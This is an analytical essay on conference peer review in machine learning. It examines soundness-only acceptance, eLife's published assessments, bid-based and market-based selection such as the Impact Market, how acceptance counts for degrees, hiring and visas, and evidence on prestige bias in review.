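Reviewers ought to agree more about whether a paper is sound than about whether its results will matter in five years. If one reviewer finds a gap in a proof, the others can check the same line and the author can try to fix it. They can't check a prediction about importance this way. But the only direct evidence that reviewers agree more about soundness is the informal comment that fatal flaws didn't cause the split decisions of 2014.

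Experiments are harder to judge than proofs. Whether they support a claim may depend on how many datasets and competing methods the authors tried, and reviewers can always ask for one more. Sankaralingam proposes that the committee consider only whether a paper is sound, rigorous and a non-trivial advance on existing work. He expects some reviewers to ask for more experiments in bad faith. One who can no longer reject a paper as unimportant might demand a test on 10,000 graphics processors, knowing that no university group has them. To prevent this, he suggests that the chairs publish reasonable standards before reviewing starts, such as a statement that small-scale tests are acceptable.

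His third criterion reintroduces some judgment of significance, because reviewers will disagree about which advances are trivial. Terry's requirement of "something new" is looser, since checks of old results count. Changing the instructions may not be enough in any case. Terry served on the committee of MobiSys 2012, a mobile systems conference that was trying to accept more papers than usual, and saw how hard it was to get reviewers to accept even slightly more.

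Checking soundness properly may also take longer than judging significance, because a reader can form an opinion of an idea's importance from a summary but has to read the details to find a mistake. Halpern and Parkes observed that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do. In the staged funnel, twenty people can rank a paper's summary in a total of about two hours, at six minutes each, while three full readings take six hours.

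In July 2026, TMLR's editors began an experiment to test whether language models can help judge soundness. Every submission gets one AI-generated review, limited to soundness, alongside the usual human ones. This limit makes sense because people can check a claimed error for themselves. But an error the model missed would be harder to notice, especially if human reviewers started to rely on the model.

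A conference that published all sound papers could use the stages of the funnel in reverse. With three reviewers per paper, checking 1,000 submissions would take 6,000 hours, as now. If 500 passed, ranking their summaries to choose posters and talks would take another 1,000 hours, bringing the total to about a sixth more than today's. Using two reviewers per paper would cut the total to 5,000 hours, but this would work only if two people who no longer had to argue about significance could check a paper as well as three do today.

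## Can selection be advice instead of a verdict?

If a conference published every sound paper, its organisers would still have to choose which ones to put on stage, but they could offer that choice as advice. Selection is advisory when the selectors give their names and criteria, present their choices as recommendations, and don't change the status of the other papers. A paper they don't choose stays in the proceedings, so its authors have no reason to submit it elsewhere.

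Some selection is unavoidable. Reading the abstracts of all 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track would take 176 hours at two minutes each, so readers rely on signals. Sankaralingam argues that on arXiv these are the authors' reputation, their institution and their skill at promoting work on social media. People who favour advisory selection want more of the choosing to happen in the open, so that readers can judge whether a recommendation suits them. For example, a theorist can ignore a recommendation if the committee says it chose the paper because hospitals could soon use the method, but would have much less to go on knowing only that NeurIPS accepted it.

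Acceptance also gives very different papers the same label. At the 2017 meeting of ISCA, a selective conference on computer architecture, 10 of the 55 papers received about three-quarters of the citations. In a recommendation, the selectors can say how strongly they favour a paper, and why.

### Publishing the assessment

TMLR's editors already give advice on a small scale when they certify some of the papers they publish, since a paper doesn't need a certification to be published there.

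Since early 2023, the life-science journal eLife has published every paper it sends to reviewers, along with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment grades the significance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Authors can then revise the paper and get a new assessment, or declare the current version final.

eLife still turns most papers away. In the first two years it received 12,228 submissions and sent 27.3% of them to reviewers. Editors make that choice before review, so the other authors get a verdict without the reviews.

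Most authors still listen to their reviewers when rejection is no longer possible. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson followed 2,051 articles to their final versions and found that only 3.6% became final without any revision. The rating of the evidence rose for 43.8% of the articles, stayed the same for 53.7% and fell for 2.4%. Ratings of significance changed less often, staying the same for 76.1%, presumably because it is easier to add an experiment than to make a question more important.

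Reviewers had first called the evidence in 41 of these articles inadequate. In their final versions, 22 of those reached "solid" or better and 19 did not. Readers who find one of the 19 through a citation may not know this unless they read the assessment. Adamson also left out 516 papers that had no final version by the end of 2025, and some of their authors may have given up on revising. Authors revise for conventional journals too, so the figures can't show that eLife's system leads them to improve their papers more.

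Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science index, responded by listing eLife only in part, so eLife lost its impact factor, a score based on how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The Publication Plan's *Over 100 institutions back eLife’s reviewed preprint model* (2025) reports that more than 100 institutions declared their support for the model. Submissions fell in late 2024 after the news, then stayed fairly stable through 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, eLife's chief magazine editor and executive director.

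The quality of the papers apparently didn't fall. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* compares reviewers' ratings from the last year of the journal's old system with ratings from before and after Clarivate's decision, and finds very similar distributions. But reviewers may grade papers against the others they see, which would hide a gradual decline.

### Selecting for a stated purpose

In 2025 NeurIPS ran its first track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The organisers chose 40 of the 496 papers they considered, about 8%. According to NeurIPS (2025), they kept the number small to give each paper more attention, with new presentation formats and help in communicating its message. They wanted papers that would start a broad discussion, so they left out some with high technical merit that required specialised knowledge or dealt mainly with technical methods.

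This is a sensible way to plan a debate, since a correct argument that few people can follow will not start one. But the organisers gave the papers they didn't choose an ordinary rejection. They encouraged authors with good reviews to submit elsewhere, but made their decisions so late that they overlapped with other conferences' schedules. Rejection can also keep a position paper off arXiv, under a rule that *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) dates to October 2025.

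The organisers also admitted that authors needed much clearer guidance about what to submit, so some presumably learned the real criteria by being rejected. If NeurIPS had announced the criteria in advance, published every sound position paper and given 40 of them the extra attention, the same selection of 40 would have been advice.

### Measuring interest

Conferences already collect some information about what people want to hear about, because reviewers bid on papers to show which they would like to review or avoid. The computer scientist Lars Kotthoff proposes counting these bids when deciding which papers to accept. Many bids would help a paper on a subject people care about, even if the work was immature, and a lack of bids would count against a paper with good reviews. Kotthoff would still have conferences accept or reject papers, but organisers could also use bids to choose talks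 from papers they had already published.

Bids are a patchy measure of interest. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that most bids were negative, that 27% of reviewers made 90% of all bids, and that 1,201 reviewers made at most two positive bids. *Capitalizing on order effects in the bids of peer-reviewed conferences* found that at 42 computer-science conferences, papers submitted later got fewer bids, apparently because they were lower on the list. Organisers could correct this by showing each reviewer the papers in a different order.

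Dishonest bidding is harder to correct. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) deals with reviewers who bid to get particular papers. If bids also decided who gave talks, people would have another reason to bid for their friends. A reviewer may also bid for a paper just because it looks quick to review. Organisers could reasonably use bids to choose room sizes for talks, since a mistake there does little harm, but bids alone are too weak to decide who speaks.

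Authors know more than bidders about their own work. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) describes an experiment at a large AI conference in which authors ranked their own submissions. These rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. They could help organisers choose among one author's papers, but they don't directly compare papers by different authors. Authors might also stop ranking honestly if a talk depended on the ranking.

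### Rewarding reviewers for being right early

A more elaborate system would reward people for making good recommendations. *TrueReview* (De Alfaro and Faella, 2017) proposed that authors post papers first and that reviewers then choose which ones to rate. The ratings would rank the papers without dividing them into accepted and rejected. A conference might give talks to the year's 30 highest-ranked papers and posters to the next 50.

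Reviewers would earn points towards a public ranking of their own. Let *x* be a reviewer's rating of a paper, *p* the average of the earlier ratings and *q* the average of the later ones. The bonus is

(*p* − *q*)² × *f*((*x* − *q*)²),

where *f* falls from 1 for a perfect rating to 0 for the largest possible error. The first factor rewards choosing a paper that other people have misjudged, and the second rewards rating it accurately.

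Suppose earlier ratings average 4 out of 10, a reviewer gives 8, and later ratings average 7. The first factor is 9 and the squared error is 1. A reviewer who copied the earlier average would have a squared error of 9 and earn less. If the average were 7 both before and after, even a perfect rating would earn nothing, because it would add no information.

De Alfaro and Faella simulated 1,000 people rating 1,000 papers. After 3,000 reviews, the error in the papers' ratings had fallen to 8% of its starting value, compared with 24% to 30% when people chose papers at random. Rewarding accuracy alone worked badly when reviewers took earlier ratings into account. They concentrated on papers whose ratings were already reliable and neglected about 700 others, so 79% of the error remained.

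In the mathematical model, reviewers have a reason to be honest if everyone else is, provided that their judgments are unbiased and their errors independent. These are strong assumptions. If a fashionable topic impresses everyone, each reviewer's inflated rating will match the later ones and earn a good bonus. De Alfaro and Faella acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a good paper from one that merely seems good to everybody.

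### The Impact Market

In December 2025, Sankaralingam proposed an Impact Market, which would check experts' recommendations against what later happened to the papers. The conference would first publish all the sound papers, which he expects to be 40–50% of submissions. Experts would then "invest" tokens in the ones they thought would matter.

The investors would be the program committee and anyone with more than five papers at earlier meetings of the conference. Each would get 100 tokens and an investor rating starting at 1.0. They would have to spend 40 tokens on five to ten randomly assigned papers from other institutions, and could spend the other 60 on any papers, with a maximum of 10 per paper.

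A paper's Net Invested Score is the sum of its tokens, each multiplied by the investor's rating:

*NIS* = *T*₁*R*₁ + *T*₂*R*₂ + … + *T*ₙ*R*ₙ,

where *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens from investor *i* and *R*ᵢ is that investor's rating.

After three years, the organisers would measure each paper's impact by its citations, the use of its code and data, and its adoption in later research. They would adjust for differences between subfields and give less weight to citations from the authors' own network. Investors who had backed high-impact papers would gain influence, and the others would lose some. Sankaralingam gives 1.1 and 0.9 as examples of the new ratings but no formula for calculating them.

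The table covers three investors. Papers A and B appear in the first year, when every investor's rating is 1.0. Three years later, A has had much more impact than B, so the ratings of investors 1 and 2, who favoured A, rise to 1.1 and investor 3's falls to 0.9. Papers C and D appear after that.

| Paper | Investor 1 | Investor 2 | Investor 3 | Total tokens | Net Invested Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
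| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 18.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 16.0 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 12.1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 10.1 |

C and D receive the same number of tokens, but C scores higher because its investors have been right before. Ratings adjust slowly. If they changed by 10% a year, compounded, an investor who was right five times in a row would have 2.7 times the influence of one who was wrong five times. With the three-year wait before the first adjustment, reaching that gap would take at least seven years, longer than most doctorates.

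Sankaralingam also writes of experts "shorting" overrated papers, the way traders bet against a stock. But the wallet he describes holds only positive tokens, so under his formula nobody can lower a paper's score.

He suggests keeping all investments secret for a year, then publishing them under pseudonyms, and revealing the names after five years. This would protect a junior professor from pressure by senior colleagues. It would also keep readers from knowing who gave the advice until it was years old.

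### What the simulation assumed

Sankaralingam has tested the market only in simulation. He started with 600 sound papers, of which 120 were high-impact "gems", 360 were middling and 120 were marginal. The 200 investors were mostly unskilled, with an average skill of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. He measured how many gems ended up among the 120 highest-scoring papers.

The Impact Market found 28% of the gems when the organisers assigned all the papers, and 86.7% when investors chose for themselves. His simulation of the present system found 34%, but he assumed that committees chose 200 of the 600 papers more or less at random, which would yield about a third of the gems.

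In the version with free choice, each investor looks at 50 abstracts and picks 20 papers by their attractiveness, which is

*R* × true value + (1 − *R*) × hype,

where *R* is the investor's skill. Consider a gem with a true value of 10 and a hype of 5, and a middling paper with a value of 6 and a hype of 9. To an investor with a skill of 0.25 their attractiveness is 6.25 and 8.25, so the middling paper wins. At 0.8 the figures are 9.0 and 6.6, and the gem wins. The preference switches at a skill of 0.5, and about one in eight of the simulated investors is above that level. The market succeeds because these few investors find the gems and bet heavily on them.

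The simulation favours skilled investors more than the real market would. It assumes they can sense a paper's true value from its abstract, and it sets every investor's rating equal to their true skill from the start. In the real market everyone would start at 1.0, and the organisers would need years to learn who was skilled. The simulation also omits the limit of 10 tokens per paper, so an expert can put 40 on one favourite.

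The result also depends on how many papers each investor evaluates. Sankaralingam recommends 10, and at that number the low-skill market found 65% of the gems. The 86.7% result required 20 papers per investor. He calculates that a program committee member at a conference with 850 submissions would handle about 21 papers, up from 19 now, but 10 of the 21 would need no written review.

The simulation shows that a market can find good papers if some investors recognise them and the organisers know which investors to trust. It can't show whether either condition holds. Sankaralingam suggests testing this by running the market at one conference, without affecting its decisions, and checking the scores three years later. He designed the market mainly for computer systems conferences, where researchers often share reusable code and data. A conference as large as NeurIPS would need about 20 markets,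 one for each research area.

### Would it become a popularity contest?

Any system that relies on volunteers has to get them to look at obscure papers. In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) proposes replacing journals with public comments and votes, but concedes that getting attention for such papers is a serious difficulty. Only about 7% of preprints posted in 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two archives for biology and medicine, received any comments over roughly seven months. Lorig would have a small group of editors request a minimum number of reviews for every paper.

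The Impact Market's 40 compulsory tokens serve the same purpose, but they offer limited protection. If 200 investors were each assigned five to ten of 600 papers, a paper would get between 1.7 and 3.3 assigned readers on average, no more than it gets from reviewers now, and they would give it about 13 tokens. A paper that 30 investors had heard of and liked could collect 300. Somebody would open every paper, but the free tokens would largely determine the top of the ranking.

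People may also copy each other's judgments. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* found no evidence of this in reviewers' discussions of about 1,500 papers, but that result may not apply to hundreds of investors watching a running total, because each discussion involved only a few reviewers talking in private. Sankaralingam suggests that investors commit all their tokens before seeing any scores. That would stop them from copying the early totals, but they could still be influenced by the same social media posts.

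### Gaming and self-fulfilling advice

A group of friends could agree to invest in one another's papers. Sankaralingam replies that they would lose influence three years later unless the papers turned out to matter, and that it would be hard to fake citations, software use and adoption all at once. He also expects the published records to expose groups whose members invest in and cite one another's papers.

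These defences are better than the present system's, but the penalty comes late and doesn't take away what the author gained. An author could use an inflated score to get a job in the first year, and the friends would lose only some of their future influence. Someone about to retire or move to industry would lose almost nothing.

Even if investors are honest, a high score brings a paper readers, some of whom will cite it, and those citations will then seem to confirm that the investors were right. Tran and colleagues suspected a similar effect at ICLR. Sankaralingam's trial could avoid this effect if the organisers kept the scores secret for the full three years. Once a conference published the scores, it could no longer tell clearly whether investors had predicted a paper's success or helped to cause it.

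Authors would adapt as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick signs of merit. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is α + β*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that rely on quick signs. If α is −2 and β is 5, for example, acceptance-oriented work has the advantage once *y* exceeds 40%. More of this work can increase the reviewing load, which gives reviewers more reason to rely on quick signs, and the field can get stuck in this state even though nobody wants it.

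Their model is theoretical, and its numerical examples use illustrative values. But the same thing could happen with impact scores, because investors would do best by backing topics that reliably attract citations, and authors would notice. Sankaralingam concedes that investors might undervalue work that breaks with accepted ideas, which can take many years to be recognised. He suggests a bonus for people who spot such work early, but says it is hard to identify automatically.

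### When advice turns back into a verdict

Sankaralingam wants authors to put their scores on their CVs, such as "98th percentile". This makes the Impact Market as much a new kind of certification as a source of advice. If a hiring committee counted only papers above the 90th percentile, an author at the 89th would be in much the same position as someone whose paper NeurIPS narrowly rejected, except that their own paper would be in the proceedings. People can come to treat even a modest label as a verdict. TMLR's J2C Certification can lead to a conference poster, so authors who don't get it may feel they have failed.

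Lorig would have people consider votes when forming their own judgment, and suggests that scholarly societies publish collections of papers they recommend. Several lists would be harder to turn into a single cut-off than one score, and together they would leave out fewer good papers. If a good paper had an even chance of appearing on any one list, five independent lists would all leave it out only about 3% of the time, compared with half the time for a single list. Real lists would overlap more, because the people choosing the papers would often share tastes and sources.

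The hardest condition to meet may be that an unselected paper keeps its standing. Researchers already worry about resubmission bias, where reviewers judge a paper more harshly because they know another conference rejected it. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 participants in ICLR 2025. More than 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% wanted conferences to release rejected manuscripts. About 41% ranked resubmission bias as the most important effect of making everything public, ahead of benefits such as fairer decisions.

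Among the authors, 28.4% said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews. The true share is probably higher, because ICLR publishes them and people who always avoid it would not have received the survey. Of the 411 who gave a reason, 235 mentioned resubmission bias. Others feared that an unfair or outdated criticism would stay attached to their paper permanently.

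The survey measures what people fear, not how much harm open reviews do. They may also have benefits. Rao and colleagues used AI to compare reviews from ICLR 2023 with reviews from NeurIPS 2022, which published fewer of its reviews, and found the ICLR reviews about 6.5% more correct. The two conferences differ in other ways, so openness may not be the reason.

Publishing all sound papers would solve much of the resubmission problem, but a low public score could still hurt authors, because employers and readers might treat it as a rejection. TMLR's certifications avoid this by adding only praise, but readers then get no warning like eLife's when a published paper has weak evidence.

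## What would authors, employers and readers lose without the verdict?

Universities, employers and governments have written conference acceptance into their rules. If a conference began publishing every sound paper, acceptance would no longer mean what it used to, but a student's degree or a researcher's visa could still depend on it until those rules changed.

### How acceptance counts for authors

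For some doctoral students, a single acceptance is enough to graduate. Lanzhou University's *Graduation Requirements*, apparently written for one research group, lets a student qualify with one paper at a venue that the China Computer Federation (CCF) ranks Class A, its top grade. A student can also qualify with one paper in a well-ranked journal, or with three in Class B venues or ordinary indexed journals. Class B conference papers count only if the student presents them at the main conference. Read literally, this rule excludes a Class B conference paper published without a poster or talk.

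Hong Kong Baptist University's *General Regulations for the Doctor of Philosophy (PhD) Degree* list an oral or poster presentation at a reputable conference, workshop or exhibition separately from any publications the faculty requires. A student could meet the presentation requirement at a workshop after the main conference had rejected the paper.

Employers differ in the publication record they ask for. Google DeepMind wanted a strong record at top conferences or journals, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for its *Research Scientist, Information Quality* job, whose advertisement closed in April 2026. For *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026), Google required only a submission to a conference, journal or public repository, so a preprint would qualify. Google set a similar minimum for *Research Scientist, Paradigms of Intelligence* but preferred candidates with first- or last-author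 papers at top venues. Low acceptance rates have also helped conference papers count in promotion cases at many American universities.

Researchers who want to settle in the United States can petition as people of "extraordinary ability". *Extraordinary Ability* (2025), a chapter of the USCIS policy manual, generally requires petitioners without a major prize to provide at least three of ten kinds of evidence. One kind is scholarly articles, which include published presentations at recognised conferences. Acceptance rates aren't part of this criterion, so a paper from a less selective NeurIPS could still count.

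Officers then consider whether all the evidence puts the person among the small percentage at the top of the field, and a selective acceptance might help more at that stage. But USCIS tells officers that publication does not necessarily show that a contribution has major significance. Citations and detailed expert letters can help show it.

Travel money can also depend on the conference's standing with a funder. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended its funding for scholars to attend that year's NeurIPS and stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its project grants. Acceptance there therefore lost some of its career value in China before reviewers had read the papers. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the dispute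 began when NeurIPS announced it would bar papers from organisations on a US sanctions list. NeurIPS later apologised for an error and narrowed the rule, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*.

### What employers learn from it

Acceptance gives employers a free opinion from outside their organisation. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues allow three hours per review, or about 375,000 hours in all. If ICLR accepts 32% of the papers, as it did in 2024 and 2025, that comes to about 29 hours of reviewing for each accepted paper.

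*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) argues that acceptance at ICLR remains a strong sign of quality because the acceptance rate has stayed between 30% and 40%. But the rate shows only what share of papers get in, and it would be just as stable if ICLR chose a third of its submissions by lottery.

In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half by quality. An employer who knew only that someone had submitted a paper would put the chance that it was in the top half at 50%. An acceptance would raise that chance to 78%, and a rejection would lower it to 37%.

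Sankaralingam thinks employers would replace this information with something worse. He warns that simply raising acceptance rates to 50% would destroy the scarcity that hiring managers, tenure committees and funders depend on. They would then turn to less transparent signs of prestige, such as institutional pedigree and personal networks. He designed the Impact Market to give them a new scarce signal.

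A rough calculation shows what an outsider could lose. Suppose an employer thinks a famous lab's paper has a 60% chance of being in the top half and an unknown lab's paper has a 40% chance. The table shows these estimates updated with the simulated acceptance rates for the two halves.

| Where the author works | Before any decision | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous lab | 60% | 84% | 47% |
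| Unknown lab | 40% | 70% | 28% |

An acceptance moves the outsider ahead of a famous lab's author who has no decision yet, so the outsider would stay behind if conferences stopped making decisions. This assumes that fame doesn't influence the decision, and the 60% and 40% figures are only illustrations.

The table also shows that noisy decisions can hurt individual outsiders. In the simulation, the conference rejects half the papers in the top half, partly because it has too few places for them all. An outsider who wrote one of the rejected papers looks worse to the employer than before submitting, and someone at the start of a career may have no acceptances to offset the rejection. Conference decisions can therefore help outsiders as a group and still be a poor basis for judging any one of them.

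### Does acceptance bring readers?

Papers from selective conferences tend to get more citations. Acceptance itself may attract citations, but the committees were also trying to choose good papers. Separating the two effects would require comparing equally good papers with different labels. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that nobody can run a trial in which a conference accepts papers at random. It adds that authors who expect few citations may choose less competitive conferences.

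Economists often compare cases just above and just below a threshold, where luck largely determines who gets through. ICLR doesn't have a sharp enough threshold for this. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. Even within this band, the acceptance rate rose from about 12% at the bottom to 86% at the top. Area chairs also read the reviews and the authors' replies, so an accepted paper may be better than a rejected one with the same score. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment, which sent some papers to two committees, doesn't provide this comparison either, because the chairs accepted every such paper that either committee wanted.

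Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, came closer to holding quality constant. They found 4,532 pairs of apparently identical articles, with the same title, first author and number of references, published in journals with different impact factors. The copies in the higher-impact journals averaged 11.9 citations, compared with 6.33 for the others. The difference was nearly threefold in engineering and technology, but mathematics showed no difference.

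This is good evidence that the place of publication affects citations, but it may exaggerate the effect. Someone citing the work needs to cite only one copy and will probably choose the one in the better-known journal. If the lesser-known journal had the only copy, some of those people would have cited it there.

A comparison within AI gives a similar figure. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched each language-technology paper at general machine-learning conferences with the three most similar papers published the same year at specialist conferences. The papers at the general conferences had about 75% more citations. But papers on the same subject aren't always equally good. All of these papers had also been accepted somewhere, so the difference shows the effect of a particular conference more than the effect of acceptance.

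*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* offers a partial check on quality because authors ranked their own submissions. The table shows average citations over 16 months.

| Conference's decision | Author's top-ranked paper | Author's lowest-ranked paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Rejected | 12.4 | 6.4 |

Accepted papers had about 2.2 times as many citations as rejected papers in both columns. Authors' opinions of their papers can't explain this, but each author ranked only their own work, so the reviewers may have known something that the ranking didn't capture. Acceptance itself therefore probably raises citations by a factor of less than 2.2.

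The evidence on talks has the same weakness. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) found that at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, the median oral paper of 2008 had more than twice as many citations as the median poster. Both groups included papers with few citations and papers with many. *Citation impact analysis of research papers* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2014) also found a higher average for orals at three computer science conferences, but the difference did not necessarily hold among the most cited papers.

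*The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) estimates how much publicity a spotlight or oral gives a paper from the citation gap between those papers and others at CVPR. This attributes the whole gap to publicity and assumes the committee had no skill in choosing. CVPR allows a better test because it gave these labels to 11.9% of papers in 2015 and 32.0% in 2016. A researcher with the review scores could compare papers that earned a label in 2016 with similar papers from 2015 that did not.

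The timetable study by Teplitskiy and colleagues isolates the benefit of the talk itself, but it does not measure the honour of being chosen to give one.

Together, these studies suggest that a prestigious label brings a paper more readers, perhaps many more, which benefits its author. But readers have limited time, so much of that attention must come at the expense of other papers, and readers gain only if the label leads them to better work. The label is most useful to them in a paper's first months, before it has any citations. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found that early citations predicted later ones much better than the place of publication did.

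### Careful work and rushed work

The chance of rejection could encourage authors to check their proofs and run missing experiments. Noisy decisions weaken that incentive. In the simulated ICLR 2027, a paper right at the cut-off had a 40% chance of acceptance and one in the top tenth had a 75% chance. An author who could write either one excellent paper or two borderline ones would expect 0.75 acceptances from the excellent paper and 0.8 from the two borderline ones, so writing two is slightly better if employers count acceptances.

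Bengio blames deadlines for rushed work. His group faced a new one roughly every two months, and he estimated that doctoral students were finishing with at least 50% more papers than they did 20 or 30 years earlier. He thought many of these papers would not have been submitted in the past and might contain errors or add little. This is one experienced researcher's impression, without measurements, but he had seen it happen in his own group.

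Bengio's complaint is compatible with demanding review, since a journal can set a high standard without a deadline. A conference that accepts nearly everything can still have a deadline. If he is right, an annual deadline for soundness checks would still produce rushed papers, and a conference could avoid that by reviewing all year.

Evidence from journals is mixed on whether review makes work more careful. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues looked for clusters of results that were only just statistically significant, a sign that researchers may have adjusted their analysis to reach significance. They found the clusters in papers as first submitted, and review did little to change the overall pattern. Reviewers also favoured significant results, which could encourage the practice. The study can't show how authors would have behaved if they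 had expected no review.

Rejection may have some benefits. Marginal Revolution's *Rejection is Good for Citation (maybe)* (2018) discusses a study in which papers that an earlier journal had rejected got more citations than papers sent straight to the journal that published them. The researchers thought review had improved the rejected papers, but the post points out that reviewers might instead be more likely to reject better papers.

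### What could replace the verdict?

Journal acceptance would be the easiest replacement, since both the Lanzhou rules and the DeepMind advertisement already allow it. NeurIPS also gives some journal papers a place at its meeting. But acceptance by a journal that takes all sound work isn't a scarce signal, and a very selective journal may have the same trouble as a conference in judging papers near its cut-off.

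Grades would give employers more detail than a single accept-or-reject decision, and an author who narrowly missed one grade would still have the grade below. But grades for importance would be rough. At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers scored each paper's likely impact. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that these scores had a statistically significant but small correlation with accepted papers' later citations. The correlation between the two committees' impact scores for the same papers was only 0.27.

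Employers could also read a few papers that each applicant picked from their own work. The self-ranking study suggests that authors choose fairly well, since their top-ranked papers got about twice as many citations as their lowest-ranked ones. Applicants might choose differently with a job at stake, but they would have little reason to submit work they thought was weak.

Reading every applicant's papers would take too long. At three hours per paper and three papers per applicant, a hiring committee would need 1,800 hours for 200 applicants and 90 hours for a shortlist of ten. The committee could read the shortlisted applicants' papers before making its final choice, but it would still need a quick way to make the shortlist, and that is when it would be most tempted to rely on pedigree.

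A narrative CV, in which applicants explain their main contributions in prose, could help at that stage. It would show what someone did on a paper with twenty authors, which an acceptance can't. It would also favour people who write well about themselves, and a language model can now write such prose for anyone. Committees would have to check the claims, perhaps by asking for letters, which well-connected applicants can get more easily.

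### Who would have to move first?

A conference that changed on its own could hurt its authors. If NeurIPS published twice as many papers, the China Computer Federation could lower its grade, and students who needed a Class A paper would have to submit elsewhere. Employers have little reason to act first while they can use acceptance decisions for free.

Authors may not react quickly to a lower grade. After the CCF downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the 2026 meeting by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Visas were a bigger obstacle and kept researchers from attending. One year at one conference doesn't show whether universities still gave these papers the same credit.

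Funders and regulators can change their rules without waiting for conferences. The China Association for Science and Technology did so within days, though for political reasons, and it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese scholarly societies had fairly evaluated. AcademicJobs reports that India's University Grants Commission made a broader change in 2022, when it stopped requiring doctoral students to publish a journal paper before submitting a thesis.

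Doctoral programmes are probably the best place to start. Their examiners already read the thesis, so they learn less from an acceptance than an employer with hundreds of applicants does. A fixed publication requirement also does the most harm to students with only one or two papers. Employers could then follow Google's example and accept a preprint as the minimum. A conference could reduce the risk by announcing the change several years ahead, so that current students could graduate under the old rules, and by keeping spotlights and orals scarce for employers who still wanted a selective signal.

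## Would advisory selection still favour well-known institutions and labs?

If a conference published every sound paper, authors from little-known universities would no longer need a selective committee's approval to get published, but they would still need it to give a talk. Famous labs could receive more than their share of talks for three reasons. The people choosing talks may favour a paper because they recognise a name on it, which is called prestige bias. They may never see equally good papers from less famous places. And rich labs can run experiments that nobody else can afford, so some of their papers may deserve the extra attention.

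Publishing papers before choosing the talks makes prestige bias harder to prevent, because double-blind review ends at publication. If members of the community then rated the papers, they would see the authors' names. An unknown author could therefore gain a publication but have less chance of being chosen for a talk.

### What reviewers do when they can see the names

The chairs of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested whether authors' names affected the reviews of 500 submissions. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe assigning four reviewers to each paper, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. They used the blind reviewers' opinions as a measure of quality, then checked whether the other reviewers gave well-known authors better scores than this measure predicted.

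Reviewers who could see the names favoured well-known authors and institutions. The odds of a positive score were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if an author worked at one of the top 50 universities, and 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. In the study's model, an average paper with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a positive score from a reviewer who could see the names, and the same paper from one of the four companies had a 25% chance. Reviewers who saw names were no more generous overall, so other authors presumably got lower scores as a result.

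These figures may exaggerate the bias because the measure of quality was rough. The correlation between two blinded reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. If papers from famous labs were better in ways that the blinded reviewers missed, that difference would appear as bias in the model. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many final decisions the names would have changed.

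*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by having every reviewer judge the same manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote it together and submitted it to a finance journal. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

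This is strong evidence that a name can change a judgment, but few pairs of authors differ in fame as much as these two. The paper was also about finance, where reviewers may rely on different cues than machine-learning reviewers do.

### The record at ICLR

ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and began hiding them in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, sorted each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Scores for the most-cited third fell significantly after the change, while scores for the other two did not change significantly. The change hardly affected acceptances. About half the papers got in at the time, and many papers by prestigious authors were good enough without the boost from their authors' names.

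That is less reassuring for talks. They are so scarce that even excellent papers are close to the cut-off, so a bonus too small to affect acceptance could still decide which papers get one.

Hiding authors' names may also have improved decisions. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that it turned away fewer good papers. But Sun and colleagues point out that reviewers may instead have become harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

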